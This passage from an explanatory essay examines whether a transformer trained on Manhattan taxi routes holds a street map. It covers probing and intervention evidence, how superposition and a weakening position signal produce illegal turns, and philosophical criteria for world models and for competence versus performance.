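| Last 6 | 91.7% |
| Last 1 | 60.0% |
| None | 14.8% |

Erasing an equally large random part of the activations had no effect, and erasing the directions that encode the earlier moves reduced accuracy only to 99.0%. So the network doesn't usually work out its position by counting all the moves from the origin. Like Othello-GPT, it also has too few layers to update its position one move at a time. Presumably it combines several past positions and moves at once.

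The taxi's position determines which turns are legal, but not which one leads towards the destination. To choose a turn, the network has what Beckmann and colleagues call a goal compass, a two-dimensional plane in the residual stream in which the angle encodes the direction from the taxi to its destination. They found it by sorting rides into 16 groups by that direction and comparing the groups' average vectors. On new rides, the median error of the decoded direction was 18.1°. When they set the compass to a chosen direction and ran the network for 12 legal moves, the taxi travelled in that direction with the same median error.

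Without the compass, the taxi still follows real streets but wanders. For destinations 18 to 32 moves away, the share of rides that arrived fell from 94% to 23%, while about 99.5% of moves remained legal. Removing a random plane instead made no difference.

The network wanders because it learned from random walks. Between places 10 to 25 moves apart, its rides averaged 3.72 times the length of the shortest route. Beckmann and colleagues found a single direction that controls the wandering. Subtracting it reduced the average to 1.26 times, though slightly fewer rides then ended at the destination. Wandering contributes to the failures because it can leave the taxi far from its destination after many moves.

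### How a correct map leads to an illegal turn

The network stores its 4,516 intersection features in a small part of the residual stream, where 244 of the 1,600 dimensions contain 90% of their variation. That is too few dimensions for every feature to have an independent direction, so the features overlap, which is called superposition. The average angle between a feature and its nearest neighbour is 48.1°, so a strong signal for one intersection also partly activates others.

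Let w be the strength of the signal for the taxi's true intersection, and θ the angle between that intersection's feature and the feature of some wrong intersection. The wrong feature then has an activation of

w cos θ + n

where n is whatever unrelated activity, or noise, happens to point its way. It becomes stronger than the true feature when

n > w(1 − cos θ)

When the signal is weak, therefore, less noise is enough to cause an error, and less similar features can be confused. Beckmann and colleagues give the median signal strength and overlap for three degrees of failure. The last two columns follow from the formula, with 509 as the healthy signal because their repair experiments restore it to that level.

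| What happens | Signal w | Overlap cos θ | Noise needed | Noise needed if w were 509 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmless slip | 360 | 0.65 | 126 | 178 |
| Illegal move at a related intersection | 244 | 0.38 | 151 | 316 |
| Illegal move at an unrelated one | 171 | 0.08 | 157 | 468 |

The noise along any one direction is typically about 50 to 60. Among thousands of wrong intersections, one will sometimes reach 150, but a value above 300 should be extremely rare. The main risk for a strong signal is therefore confusion between closely aligned features.

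A typical failure, with invented moves but realistic strengths, goes like this:

1. After 65 moves, the taxi is at intersection A, still 25 moves from its destination. Streets lead north and east from A.
2. The signal for A has fallen to 244.
3. Intersection B, elsewhere in the city, has streets leading east and south. Its feature overlaps A's by 0.38, which gives it an activation of about 93. Noise adds another 160, for a total of 253, so B is now stronger than A.
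4. The later layers raise the probability of B's legal moves, east and south. The goal compass points south.
5. The network outputs south. That would be a good move at B, but there is no such street at A.

The map is right throughout, including what it encodes about B. The network has applied it to the wrong place.

Situations like the one in step 1 are almost absent from the training data. In ordinary rides, 0.1% of states are at least 60 moves into the ride with at least 20 still to go. In what Beckmann and colleagues call the stress test, which uses the same kind of origins and destinations as the drawn map, such states make up 5.4% of the total but account for 57.4% of the illegal moves.

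It is less clear why the signal weakens there. Changing the destination from a nearby one to a distant one, while keeping the taxi's position and previous moves the same, weakened the signal in 86.5% of 800 cases. The main text says that the weakening "seems to be intentional", while an appendix says that its purpose is unclear. The appendix's more cautious reading is safer. The taxi's previous moves are also less likely for the new destination, so distance may not be the only cause.

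Two experiments support the rest of the sequence. Weakening the signal and adding noise made the network produce illegal moves in late-ride states that it had handled correctly. Adding the feature of a wrong intersection led to illegal moves in up to 48% of 400 cases, and all of those moves were legal at the wrong intersection. Adding a random direction of the largest size led to illegal moves in 12% of cases.

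### Why many slips do no harm

In stress rides, the strongest feature corresponds to a wrong intersection at 1.52% of steps, or nearly once every 60 moves on average. Yet only 8.5% of these rides include an illegal move.

Many slips are harmless because intersections with similar features tend to have the same legal moves. For 61.0% of intersections, the nearest other feature belongs to an intersection with the same set of legal moves, even though the most common set occurs at fewer than one intersection in ten. Beckmann and colleagues call this affordance packing, where an affordance is a move that the intersection allows. If B in the example had also had streets leading north and east, confusing it with A could not have caused an illegal turn. The look-back window can then correct the position at the next move, because most of the earlier positions are still right. In stress rides, 67.8%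 of slips end within five moves.

(The paper's headline figure for packing is that 91% of features are closer to the average of their own group than to that of any other group. Each group's average includes the feature under test, which favours this result, especially in small groups.)

The packing clearly limits the damage from a given slip. Whether it makes the network more reliable overall is harder to say, because placing features close together also makes them easier to confuse. The researchers followed the training of a smaller network, with a residual stream of 384 numbers, on the same random walks:

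| Training step | Intersections decoded at 90% or better | Correct sets of legal moves | Features closest to their own group | Stress rides without an illegal move |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 700 | 3.8% | 38.6% | 62.6% | 2.9% |
| 1,500 | 8.8% | 86.8% | 87.1% | 3.3% |
| 10,000 | 71.1% | 99.4% | 98.3% | 48.5% |
| 45,000 | 97.6% | 99.4% | 95.2% | 87.0% |
| 300,000 | 99.6% | 98.8% | 89.0% | 95.0% |

Early in training, this network groups intersections by their legal moves, and it learns to tell the intersections in each group apart only later. This fits the 2025 fine-tuning study, in which networks tended to confuse states with the same legal moves, and it suggests that such grouping can be a stage in learning a detailed map. But most of the improvement in driving came after step 10,000, while the grouping became weaker. Next-move prediction would produce this kind of grouping whether or not the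 grouping protected the network from errors, so protection may be a side effect.

### Four kinds of failure

Beckmann and colleagues sorted 1,681 illegal moves from the stress test into four main categories and applied the same rules to the detour and compression tests.

| Category | Position code just before the illegal move | Stress | Detour | Compression |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fatal slip | A related wrong intersection is strongest | 24.7% | 32.7% | 24.9% |
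| Silent slip | The true intersection is strongest, but others contribute illegal moves | 23.9% | 9.0% | 21.7% |
| Full corruption | An unrelated intersection is strongest | 28.7% | 49.0% | 39.4% |
| Give-up slip | A signal to stop the ride is active, and the position code is noisy | 16.2% | 9.2% | 13.7% |

In the stress test, another 6.0% were unlucky draws, in which the network gave illegal moves a total probability below 0.1% but sampling picked one. The remaining 0.5% fitted no category.

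To check that the position code caused these moves, the researchers removed all the noise from it at layer 18, leaving only the signal for the true intersection. This cut the probability of illegal moves by 90% in silent slips, 80% in fatal slips, 74% in give-up slips and 63% in full corruption. Random edits of the same size had little effect.

The repair shows that the later layers choose legal moves when they receive a clean position, which is strong evidence that the illegal moves came from an error in the position code. It doesn't show what caused that error. Clearing the noise gives the network the right answer, so it would help just as much if the network had miscounted the moves or combined its past positions wrongly.

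In their abstract, Beckmann and colleagues attribute the failures to interference between overlapping features. That describes fatal slips well, and probably silent slips, but together they make up only about half of the illegal moves in the stress test and 42% in the detour test. In full corruption the wrong feature hardly overlaps with the true one, and the paper's own description places these cases outside "the superposition regime". Loss of position is the better-supported explanation for the failures as a whole.

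The definition of a silent slip is also loose. It requires the illegal move to be legal at one of the other 12 intersections among the 13 most active. A random intersection would allow the move 32% of the time, so 12 random ones would almost always include one that did. Nearly every illegal move made while the true intersection was strongest would therefore count as a silent slip, so the evidence for this category comes from the repair experiment rather than the classification.

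### The three tests of 2024 again

To control for random errors, Vafa and colleagues put one wrong turn in 20% of the routes, to match the share of the network's routes that were invalid for any reason. In the new stress test, 81% of rides reached the destination and 8.5% included an illegal turn, so about half of the failures were of other kinds, such as stopping in the wrong place or running out of moves. The control therefore had about twice as many routes with a wrong turn as the network did, but its map was still much tidier than the network's.

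So the number of wrong turns can't explain the tangle in the map, but it might be explained by what happens after them. The control can't show the effect of losing track of the taxi's position, because its taxi always continues from the correct intersection. The control also spread its errors evenly, whereas the network's errors cluster late in long rides. A fairer control would take valid routes, move the taxi to a wrong intersection late in the ride, continue correctly from there, and draw the map from the altered routes.

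In the detour test, the position signal changed about as much after a forced move as after one of the network's own, so forcing a move is not harmful in itself. The damage seems to come from routes to which the network assigns very low probability and from the unusual late-ride states that repeated forcing produces. At move 60, for example, the taxi is typically still about 30 moves from its destination.

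Beckmann and colleagues ran the compression test on 146 pairs of routes, with both routes in each pair ending at the same intersection. The network failed on 94 pairs, but the decoded position was correct after both routes in all 146. The errors came later, in the sampled continuations, about 28% of which contained an illegal move.

This rules out the simplest reading of the compression score, that the network doesn't recognise when two routes have reached the same corner. But decoding is correct whenever the right feature is the strongest. The two vectors can still differ in other ways, and so can the past positions that the network still reads. If those differences later lead the network to accept a move after one route but not the other, its predictions depend on how the taxi reached the corner, which is the kind of inconsistency Vafa and colleagues designed the test to detect.

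In the most direct test of the whole explanation, the researchers intervened at layer 11 after every move, adding the feature for the taxi's true intersection.

| Test | Original score | With true position added | Share of shortfall removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stress rides without an illegal move | 91.5% | 97.3% | 68% |
| Detour rides that reach the destination | 63.1% | 71.9% | 24% |
| Compression | 0.524 | 0.691 | 35% |

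If loss of position were the only problem and the edit fully corrected it, all three scores would be close to perfect. The edit may be too weak, since it adds the correct feature without removing the wrong ones. In the detour test, the forced turns stop only when the taxi has just enough moves left, so the network must also take something close to the shortest route from there, which random walks rarely do. Loss of position explains most of the illegal moves behind the drawn map, but on this evidence only a minority of the failures in the other two tests.

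### Networks with poor maps

Beckmann and colleagues found the faithful map in networks trained on random walks. They ran the same measurements on the two networks trained on shortest paths and on two smaller random-walk networks, one of which had an added training objective called next-latent prediction.

| | Shortest paths | Noisy shortest paths | Random walks, large | Random walks, small | Small, next-latent |
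|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intersections decoded at 90% or better | 12.7% | 17.1% | 99.6% | 99.7% | 99.9% |
| Position edit works in most cases | 14.9% | 16.9% | 94.0% | 88.5% | 87.1% |
| Street probing | 23.5% | 12.2% | 89.2% | 81.9% | 94.8% |
| Street steering, top five | 8.2% | 8.0% | 93.5% | 39.7% | 17.5% |
| Stress rides without an illegal move | 71.7% | 74.7% | 91.5% | 96.7% | 97.3% |
| Adversarial detours completed | 0.0% | 0.2% | 63.1% | 77.5% | 78.5% |
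| Compression | 0.101 | 0.054 | 0.524 | 0.523 | 0.556 |

For the two shortest-path networks, the internal measurements agree with the behavioural tests, and the 2024 conclusion still holds. Both networks have a working goal compass, with steering errors of 25.8° and 23.2°, so they can head in roughly the right direction without much of a street map. That would also explain why they do so well on familiar journeys but so badly after one wrong turn.

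The decoding score of 12.7% is far below the 91% accuracy of the 2024 probe on the same shortest-path network, mostly because the methods differ. In a separate comparison, Beckmann and colleagues decoded position from this network with a trained linear probe and got 92.3%, close to the earlier result. Their own method, which compares the current vector with each intersection's average vector, got 53.9%. The 12.7% score is lower still because it counts only intersections decoded correctly at least 90% of the time and gives rarely visited ones the same weight as busy ones.

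The shortest-path network therefore does encode the taxi's position, but a fitted probe decodes it much better than an average does. The probe's directions were worse for editing, redirecting the next move in 20.5% of cases, compared with 35.5% for the averages and 2.5% with no edit. Both methods did much worse than edits to the random-walk networks, which worked in more than 80% of cases. Low decoding accuracy in the table is poor evidence that the network lacks information about the position. The weak edits and the low accuracy on legal moves (18.1% of intersections) are better evidence that it lacks a good map with which to use that information.

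The street steering results fit the main claim poorly. The small networks drive better than the large one but do much worse on this test, and the network with the best driving scores has the lowest steering score of the three. Scores on the test also fell late in training, from 59.3% at step 30,000 to 32.2% at the end, while street probing scores rose from 72.4% to 82.6% and driving improved. Beckmann and colleagues now treat success on the steering test as sufficient but not necessary evidence that a network encodes streets. They suspect the test works badly because it gives the network only one past position, when the network normally reads several.

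This view is plausible, but they reached it after seeing the results, and it means the evidence about the small networks' streets comes from the probing test alone. For the large network, both tests support the same conclusion.

The small networks drive better than the large one, but this doesn't seem to be because they have a better map. They lose the taxi's position less often, at 0.56% and 0.24% of steps in stress rides, compared with 1.52% for the large one. They also trained on about six times as many tokens (28.4 billion against 4.7 billion), so the comparison is weak evidence about the effect of size.

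### Next-latent prediction

Teoh and colleagues developed next-latent prediction because a transformer has little reason to store the current state in one place. Attention lets it look back at any earlier move, so it can assemble what it needs for each prediction. In their method, a small extra network, f, predicts the transformer's next final-layer vector h from the current one and the next token x:

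f(hₜ, xₜ₊₁) ≈ hₜ₊₁

The training loss adds the error of this prediction to the usual next-token loss. A third term penalises f when its predicted vector gives different token probabilities from the real one. For the taxi routes, f had to predict eight steps ahead by feeding its own output back in. The transformer could make the task trivial by producing the same vector everywhere. Treating hₜ₊₁ as a fixed target at each step discourages this, as does the next-token loss. After training, the transformer runs without f.

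If both predictions were perfect, each vector would contain everything in the past that matters for the future. The network could predict a distribution for the next token from hₜ, use f to compute the next vector for any chosen token, and repeat this to the end of the sequence. Teoh and colleagues call such a vector a belief state. On the four-corner street, the corner number would be a belief state.

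The proof guarantees that the vector contains everything relevant, as a complete list of moves would. It doesn't guarantee that two routes to the same corner produce the same vector, which the compression test requires. Any tendency to discard irrelevant history has to come from training. There is some sign of this, since the next-latent network's vectors had an effective rank (a measure of how many dimensions they spread across) of 52.7, compared with 160.1 for a standard transformer of the same size.

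With random detours at 75% of moves, the added objective raised the share of valid routes from 85% to 95%. The map drawn from the network's routes still contained false streets, but they were sparse and mostly short-range. Another network, trained to predict several future tokens separately, also reached 95% on detours and had a similar effective rank of 57.7, so much of the benefit may come from training on longer-range predictions of any kind. *Toward Consistent World Models with Multi-Token Prediction and Latent Semantic Enhancement* (Zhong, Liao and colleagues, 2026) argues on theoretical grounds that multi-token prediction also moves a network towards belief states.

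Beckmann and colleagues ran their own tests on the two small networks and found that next-latent prediction made the clearest difference inside the model. Street probing rose from 81.9% to 94.8%, and the network lost the taxi's position less than half as often. Behaviour improved less, by one percentage point on adversarial detours and 0.033 on compression. With only one network trained for each objective, these behavioural gains could be due to chance.

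Beckmann and colleagues suggest a more direct remedy, training on more rides that are still far from their destination after many moves. This would also test their explanation. If the network already has the map and fails mainly because such states are unfamiliar, a modest number of these rides should remove most of its illegal turns, even in parts of the city the added rides never visit.

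## What counts as having a world model, and how to tell the explanations apart

Whether the large taxi network trained on random walks has a model of Manhattan depends on the definition. Vafa and colleagues define recovery by outputs, so the network fails because its routes are incoherent, whatever its activations contain. Li and colleagues, in their 2025 paper on definitions, instead require an internal structure that matches the world, and the network meets that standard.

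They prefer the internal standard partly because people usually want to know whether good performance will carry over to inputs unlike the ones tested. An output test could show this if it covered every legal sequence, but researchers can only test a sample of chess games or Manhattan routes.

### The formal criteria

The definition treats a network as a function f from inputs X to outputs Y and cuts it at some layer, whose activations form the space Z:

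f = f₂ ∘ f₁, where f₁: X → Z and f₂: Z → Y

The circle means "applied after". A world W produces the inputs through an observation function α: W → X. The layer contains a world model M if there are two functions, φ₁: W → M and g: Z → M, such that

φ₁ = g ∘ f₁ ∘ α

For the taxi network, these symbols could stand for the following:

| Symbol | Meaning |
|---|---|
| W | Rides through the real streets |
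| α | Writing a ride as an origin, a destination and compass directions |
| Z | The residual stream at layer 18, for every token in the ride |
| M | The current intersection |
| φ₁ | Finding the taxi on the real map |
| g | Choosing the intersection whose average vector is closest |

If the equation holds, following the taxi on the real map gives the same location as running the written ride through the first 18 layers and decoding the result. The two methods agree 99.7% of the time on new rides.

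Both φ₁ and g must come from classes of simple functions chosen beforehand, such as linear ones. Without that restriction, every network would contain a model of everything, because one could pick any g and define φ₁ to match it. Li and colleagues add further conditions, some to exclude trivial cases and others to establish use:

| Condition | Requirement | Taxi network |
|---|---|---|
| Learned | No simple h: X → M gives h = g ∘ f₁ | Supported: a linear probe scores 99%, against 10% on an untrained network |
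| Emergent | No simple h: Y → M gives h ∘ f₂ = g | Probably met: many intersections share the same legal moves |
| Causally complete | Some φ₂: M → Y gives φ₂ ∘ g = f₂ | Not met: the next move also depends on the destination |
| Causal | For some aspect A of the output, h: Y → A and φ₂: M → A give h ∘ f₂ = φ₂ ∘ g | Supported by position edits |
| Local | The equations hold only for some situations, W′ ⊂ W | Ordinary rides, but less so late in rides that are still far from the destination |

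The "learned" condition excludes structure that the data already contain. For example, word co-occurrence counts contain a rough linear model of which capital belongs to which country, so finding that relation inside a language model is weak evidence of what the network computed. The "emergent" condition excludes structure that the task requires. A network trained to output the taxi's intersection would have to encode it. Manhattan's 4,516 intersections have only 104 distinct sets of legal moves, so the moves a network allows don't identify the intersection.

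For the "causal" condition, let A be the set of moves that the network treats as legal. When Beckmann and colleagues added the feature of a wrong intersection, every resulting move that was illegal at the true intersection was legal at the wrong one, as the condition predicts. Li and colleagues recommend testing the equation on activations that no real ride produces, such as the ones these edits create.

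By these criteria, the taxi network has a learned and causal world model of the taxi's position, though it is incomplete and holds only locally. But the criteria are lenient, because Li and colleagues accept approximate equality and think that doing significantly better than chance can reasonably count as evidence of a world model. The shortest-path network would then qualify too, since a probe usually finds the intersection and position edits redirect some of its moves, yet a single detour ruins most of its routes. Saying that both networks have world models hides differences in how good the approximation is and how many situations W′ includes, which are the differences that matter most.

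### Correspondence and exploitation

The criteria so far cover only states. A map also has to preserve the relations between them. Philosophers call this structural correspondence, or isomorphism when the match is exact. If vᵢ is the internal item assigned to place i, some internal relation R* must hold between vᵢ and vⱼ whenever the real relation R, such as "a street leads from i to j", holds between i and j.

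Correspondences of this kind are too common to make something a representation on their own. Nicholas Shea argued in *Exploited isomorphism and structural representation* (2014) that a correspondence has to be used, and therefore usable, before it can help determine what a system represents. Williams (2025), in *Can structural correspondences ground real world representational content in Large Language Models?*, uses Shea's example of neurons that differ slightly in colour. Somebody could match the shades to relations between objects outside the brain, but no process in the brain responds to the shades.

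Place cells in rats are a better candidate. Each cell is most active in one location, and cells for neighbouring locations have strong connections. In several models of how mammals plan routes, the brain uses these connections to find a short path before the animal moves.

Williams divides exploitation into two parts. Causal sensitivity means later processing responds to the internal relations. Success relevance means the system does better at its task when those relations match the outside structure more closely. A frog's brain might respond to distances between patterns of neural activity that happen to match the distances between asteroids in another galaxy, but the match would not help the frog catch flies.

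Beckmann and colleagues suggest that the taxi network meets both Shea's and Williams's conditions. They cite the intersections and streets it encodes as the structure, and the position edits as evidence that the network exploits that structure. The edits alone don't establish this, because they replace one intersection with another and so test whether the network uses its representations of individual places, while Williams requires sensitivity to the relations between them.

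The street steering test comes closer, because adding an intersection's feature and feeding in a move often activates the next intersection. The network computes its current position from earlier ones, so these links between intersections probably guide later moves. A direct test would change where the network represents a street as leading, without changing the taxi's position, and check whether the moves it then generates fit the new destination.

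Success relevance depends on what counts as success, and Williams looks for this in a system's training. He imagines that Poland moves its capital to Kraków but most people keep writing "Warsaw". A network trained only to predict text would still succeed by answering "Warsaw". Further training on human judgements of whether answers are helpful and honest could give it a different task, in which that answer fails.

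On this view, a chess network trained to predict Lichess games succeeds when it predicts a weak player's blunder. But an illegal move is a failure whether the network's task is to predict games or to play them, and so is an illegal turn by the taxi.

Williams also proposes separating competing correspondences by adjusting a network's activations to match the real world more closely, then adjusting them to match the statistics of its training text, and comparing the effects on success. An experiment by Chen and colleagues (2023) did part of this. Moving a city's activations away from its true coordinates made language models worse at naming its country, while moving them closer helped much less. Williams objects that the experiment scored true answers instead of probable text and did not test the effect of word statistics.

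### Competence and performance

The argument that a system can have a good map and still drive badly resembles the distinction between competence and performance that Noam Chomsky introduced in linguistics in 1965. Competence is what a system is capable of, and performance is what it does on a particular occasion. *Performance vs. competence in human–machine comparisons* (Firestone, 2020) applies this distinction to machines and gives two examples of how psychologists have tested it.

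Babies may drop their toys because they have poor control of their hands, rather than because they know nothing about gravity. To remove that obstacle, researchers simply showed them objects, some of which seemed to float. The babies stared longer at these than at supported objects, which revealed some knowledge of gravity. Chimpanzees raised near English speakers don't learn to speak, perhaps because they have the wrong vocal tract. Researchers removed that obstacle by teaching sign language to a chimpanzee called Nim. He learned some words and short phrases but never the grammar, which strengthened the case that he lacked the underlying competence.

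Millière and Rathkopf (2024), in *Anthropocentric bias in language model evaluation*, define competence without the word "knowledge", as the computational capacity to meet a standard under ideal conditions. They describe three kinds of obstacle that can hide it in language models:

- The test may demand an unrelated skill. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) gives the example of a model that can't answer in the required format but gives the right completion a higher probability.
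- The model may have too little computation. One language model that can repeat its internal processing chose the wrong word in a sentence after a few repetitions and the right one after more.
- Another process may interfere. Some networks trained on modular addition (arithmetic that wraps around like a clock) develop a general method while memorised answers still disrupt its results.

To decide whether an obstacle is separate from the competence, Millière and Rathkopf ask whether the failure comes from the parts of the network that explain its successes or from other parts. Failures in chess games longer than 150 moves are a fairly clear case of a separate obstacle, because they probably come from untrained position vectors, which play no role in shorter games.

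The taxi network's failures are harder to excuse. Its illegal turns come mostly from noise and a weak signal in the position code, the same code it uses to drive correctly on ordinary rides. By Millière and Rathkopf's test, these failures count against its competence at tracking the taxi, and less against its map of the streets. The two aren't fully separate, though, because the position code uses the same intersection features as the map.

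*Language Models as Models of Language* (2024) asks why researchers should discount people's grammatical slips while expecting near-perfect scores from models. The taxi tests, however, compare the network with the real street map, not with a person, so human mistakes don't affect whether it recovered that map. They would matter if somebody took the network's failures to show that it lacks an ability people have, because a person who heard sixty compass directions without seeing a map would probably get lost too.

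### Can any failure be excused?

One objection to a definition that refers to ideal conditions is that almost any system would be competent if the conditions were ideal enough, and every failure could then count as a mere performance error.

Repairs can mislead for the same reason. A taxi network might never track its position, yet have later layers that produce the legal moves for any intersection they are given. Adding the true intersection after every move would stop its illegal turns. This would show that the network can apply a street map to a known position, but would be no evidence that it can work out the position itself.

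So evidence for the competence has to come from cases other than the failures being explained. Researchers should also be able to measure the proposed obstacle separately, and find it before failures more often than before comparable successes. Most importantly, they should say in advance which repair will work, roughly how well, and which similar repair won't. A successful repair is better evidence when it gives the model less of the answer.

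Beckmann and colleagues meet a good part of this standard. Their decoding results and position edits come from ordinary rides, and they measured the strength of the position signal directly. Some of their repairs also supply less than the full answer. The table shows how much of the probability of illegal moves two of these repairs removed:

| Repair | Fatal slip | Full corruption |
|---|---|---|
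| Remove the strongest wrong intersection | 55% | 34% |
| Strengthen the true intersection | 56% | 75% |

In a fatal slip, the wrong intersection is related to the true one, so removing the wrong one should help considerably. In full corruption, it is unrelated and the true signal is even weaker, so strengthening the true one should help more. The results fit these expectations, but Beckmann and colleagues present them as a check on failures they had already sorted, not as predictions. Removing the wrong intersection also requires knowing which one is right. The extra training they propose would be a stronger test because its result isn't known yet.

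The opposite objection is that a map has little value to a passenger if the network can't apply it after a long ride or a series of detours, when the passenger depends on it. The repair that adds the true intersection doesn't help in practice, because it needs a separate system that always knows where the taxi is, and that system could check the legal turns itself.

This objection is right for deciding whether to use a network, which tests under realistic conditions should settle. The cause of the failures matters more to someone who wants to fix them. If the map is accurate but the network loses track of its position, more training on unusual stages of a ride may be enough. If streets are missing from the map, the network needs training that covers them.

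### Tracking states and understanding

Even a network with an accurate and reliable map might not understand what the map represents. In *Beyond World Models*, Gupta and Pruthi (2026) argue that tracking states and the rules by which they change falls short of human understanding in at least some cases, though they don't claim that AI systems can't understand.

Their clearest example is Douglas Hofstadter's imaginary domino computer that tests whether a number is prime. Somebody sets up 641 dominoes as the input and knocks over the first. Chains of falling dominoes then check for divisors, and one stretch falls only if the machine finds a divisor. A perfect record of every domino would show that a domino in this stretch stayed up because its neighbours did, but it would leave out the better explanation, that 641 is prime.

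The same gap appears in mathematics and physics. A reader can check every step of a proof without seeing why the steps come in that order. Someone can picture the electrons in Bohr's model of the atom jumping between fixed orbits without knowing that Bohr proposed the jumps to explain why atoms emit light only at particular frequencies.

An obvious reply is to include "641 is prime" among the states. Gupta and Pruthi answer that if states can contain any abstraction, no failure of understanding could count against the world-model account. That is a fair criticism of the general theory, but claims about a particular network would still be testable. Researchers could probe the network for a representation of primality before the dominoes stop falling, edit it, and see whether the network changes its prediction about which stretch will fall. Their argument is stronger for proofs, because it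 is unclear what state would correspond to seeing why a step belongs where it does.

For the taxi and the board games, the argument limits what we could conclude from a positive result. It doesn't help explain an illegal move, since even a system with no understanding in this sense could track every state correctly.

### What each explanation predicts

The table gives each explanation in its simplest form. It has two entries for unreliable use, because a network can lose track of the state, or track the state correctly but apply the rules badly.

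| Explanation | Probes | Interventions | Repairs | Errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| State not used | Correct even just before errors | Editing the state has no effect at any layer | Correcting the state doesn't help | Unrelated to mistakes in the decoded state |
| State used but sometimes lost | Wrong or weak before errors | Edits work in ordinary cases | Strengthening the true state helps | Often legal in the wrong state, and more common in unfamiliar situations |
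| State used but rules misapplied | Correct even just before errors | Edits work in other positions | Correcting the state doesn't help | Concentrated in difficult rules, such as those for check |
| State built from local rules | Wrong on particular squares | Edits work once the network has assembled the board | Correcting the rules that misfired helps | Recur with the same local patterns |
| Different states merged | Can't separate the merged states | Swapping merged states has no effect | There is no separate signal to strengthen | Appear when the merged states begin to allow different moves |
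| Imitation of players | Board correct, and players' strength readable | Changing the estimated strength changes the quality of play | The same change restores strong moves | Weak but legal moves |
| Test artefact | Correct | Edits work | A fairer score or format helps without changing the network | Disappear under the fairer test |

Some of these explanations can be true together. Local rules describe how a network computes the board, so they may be the reason it sometimes gets the board wrong. To check this in Othello, researchers would have to find which neurons misfired just before an illegal move.

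Probing can't distinguish an unused state from misapplied rules, because the decoded board is correct before the error in both cases. Edits in other positions can separate the two explanations, but the last-layer gradients from the chess networks can't. A failed edit is weaker evidence than a successful one because it may have targeted the wrong layer or used the wrong method, as in one of Brodjian and colleagues' Othello variants.

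A network can make a move that would be legal somewhere else either because it has merged two states or because it has lost track of its position. A network that has completely merged two intersections should confuse them on every route, whereas one that has only lost track of its position should distinguish them on ordinary rides and confuse them mainly when the signal is weak.

A failure rate can also combine several of these causes. For example, wrongly predicted game endings are real errors for the chess networks trained on random games. For the Lichess network, many may be artefacts of the test, because it learned from games that often ended in resignation. Researchers therefore need to sort the failures by type and compare them with the training data before they can tell which row of the table applies.
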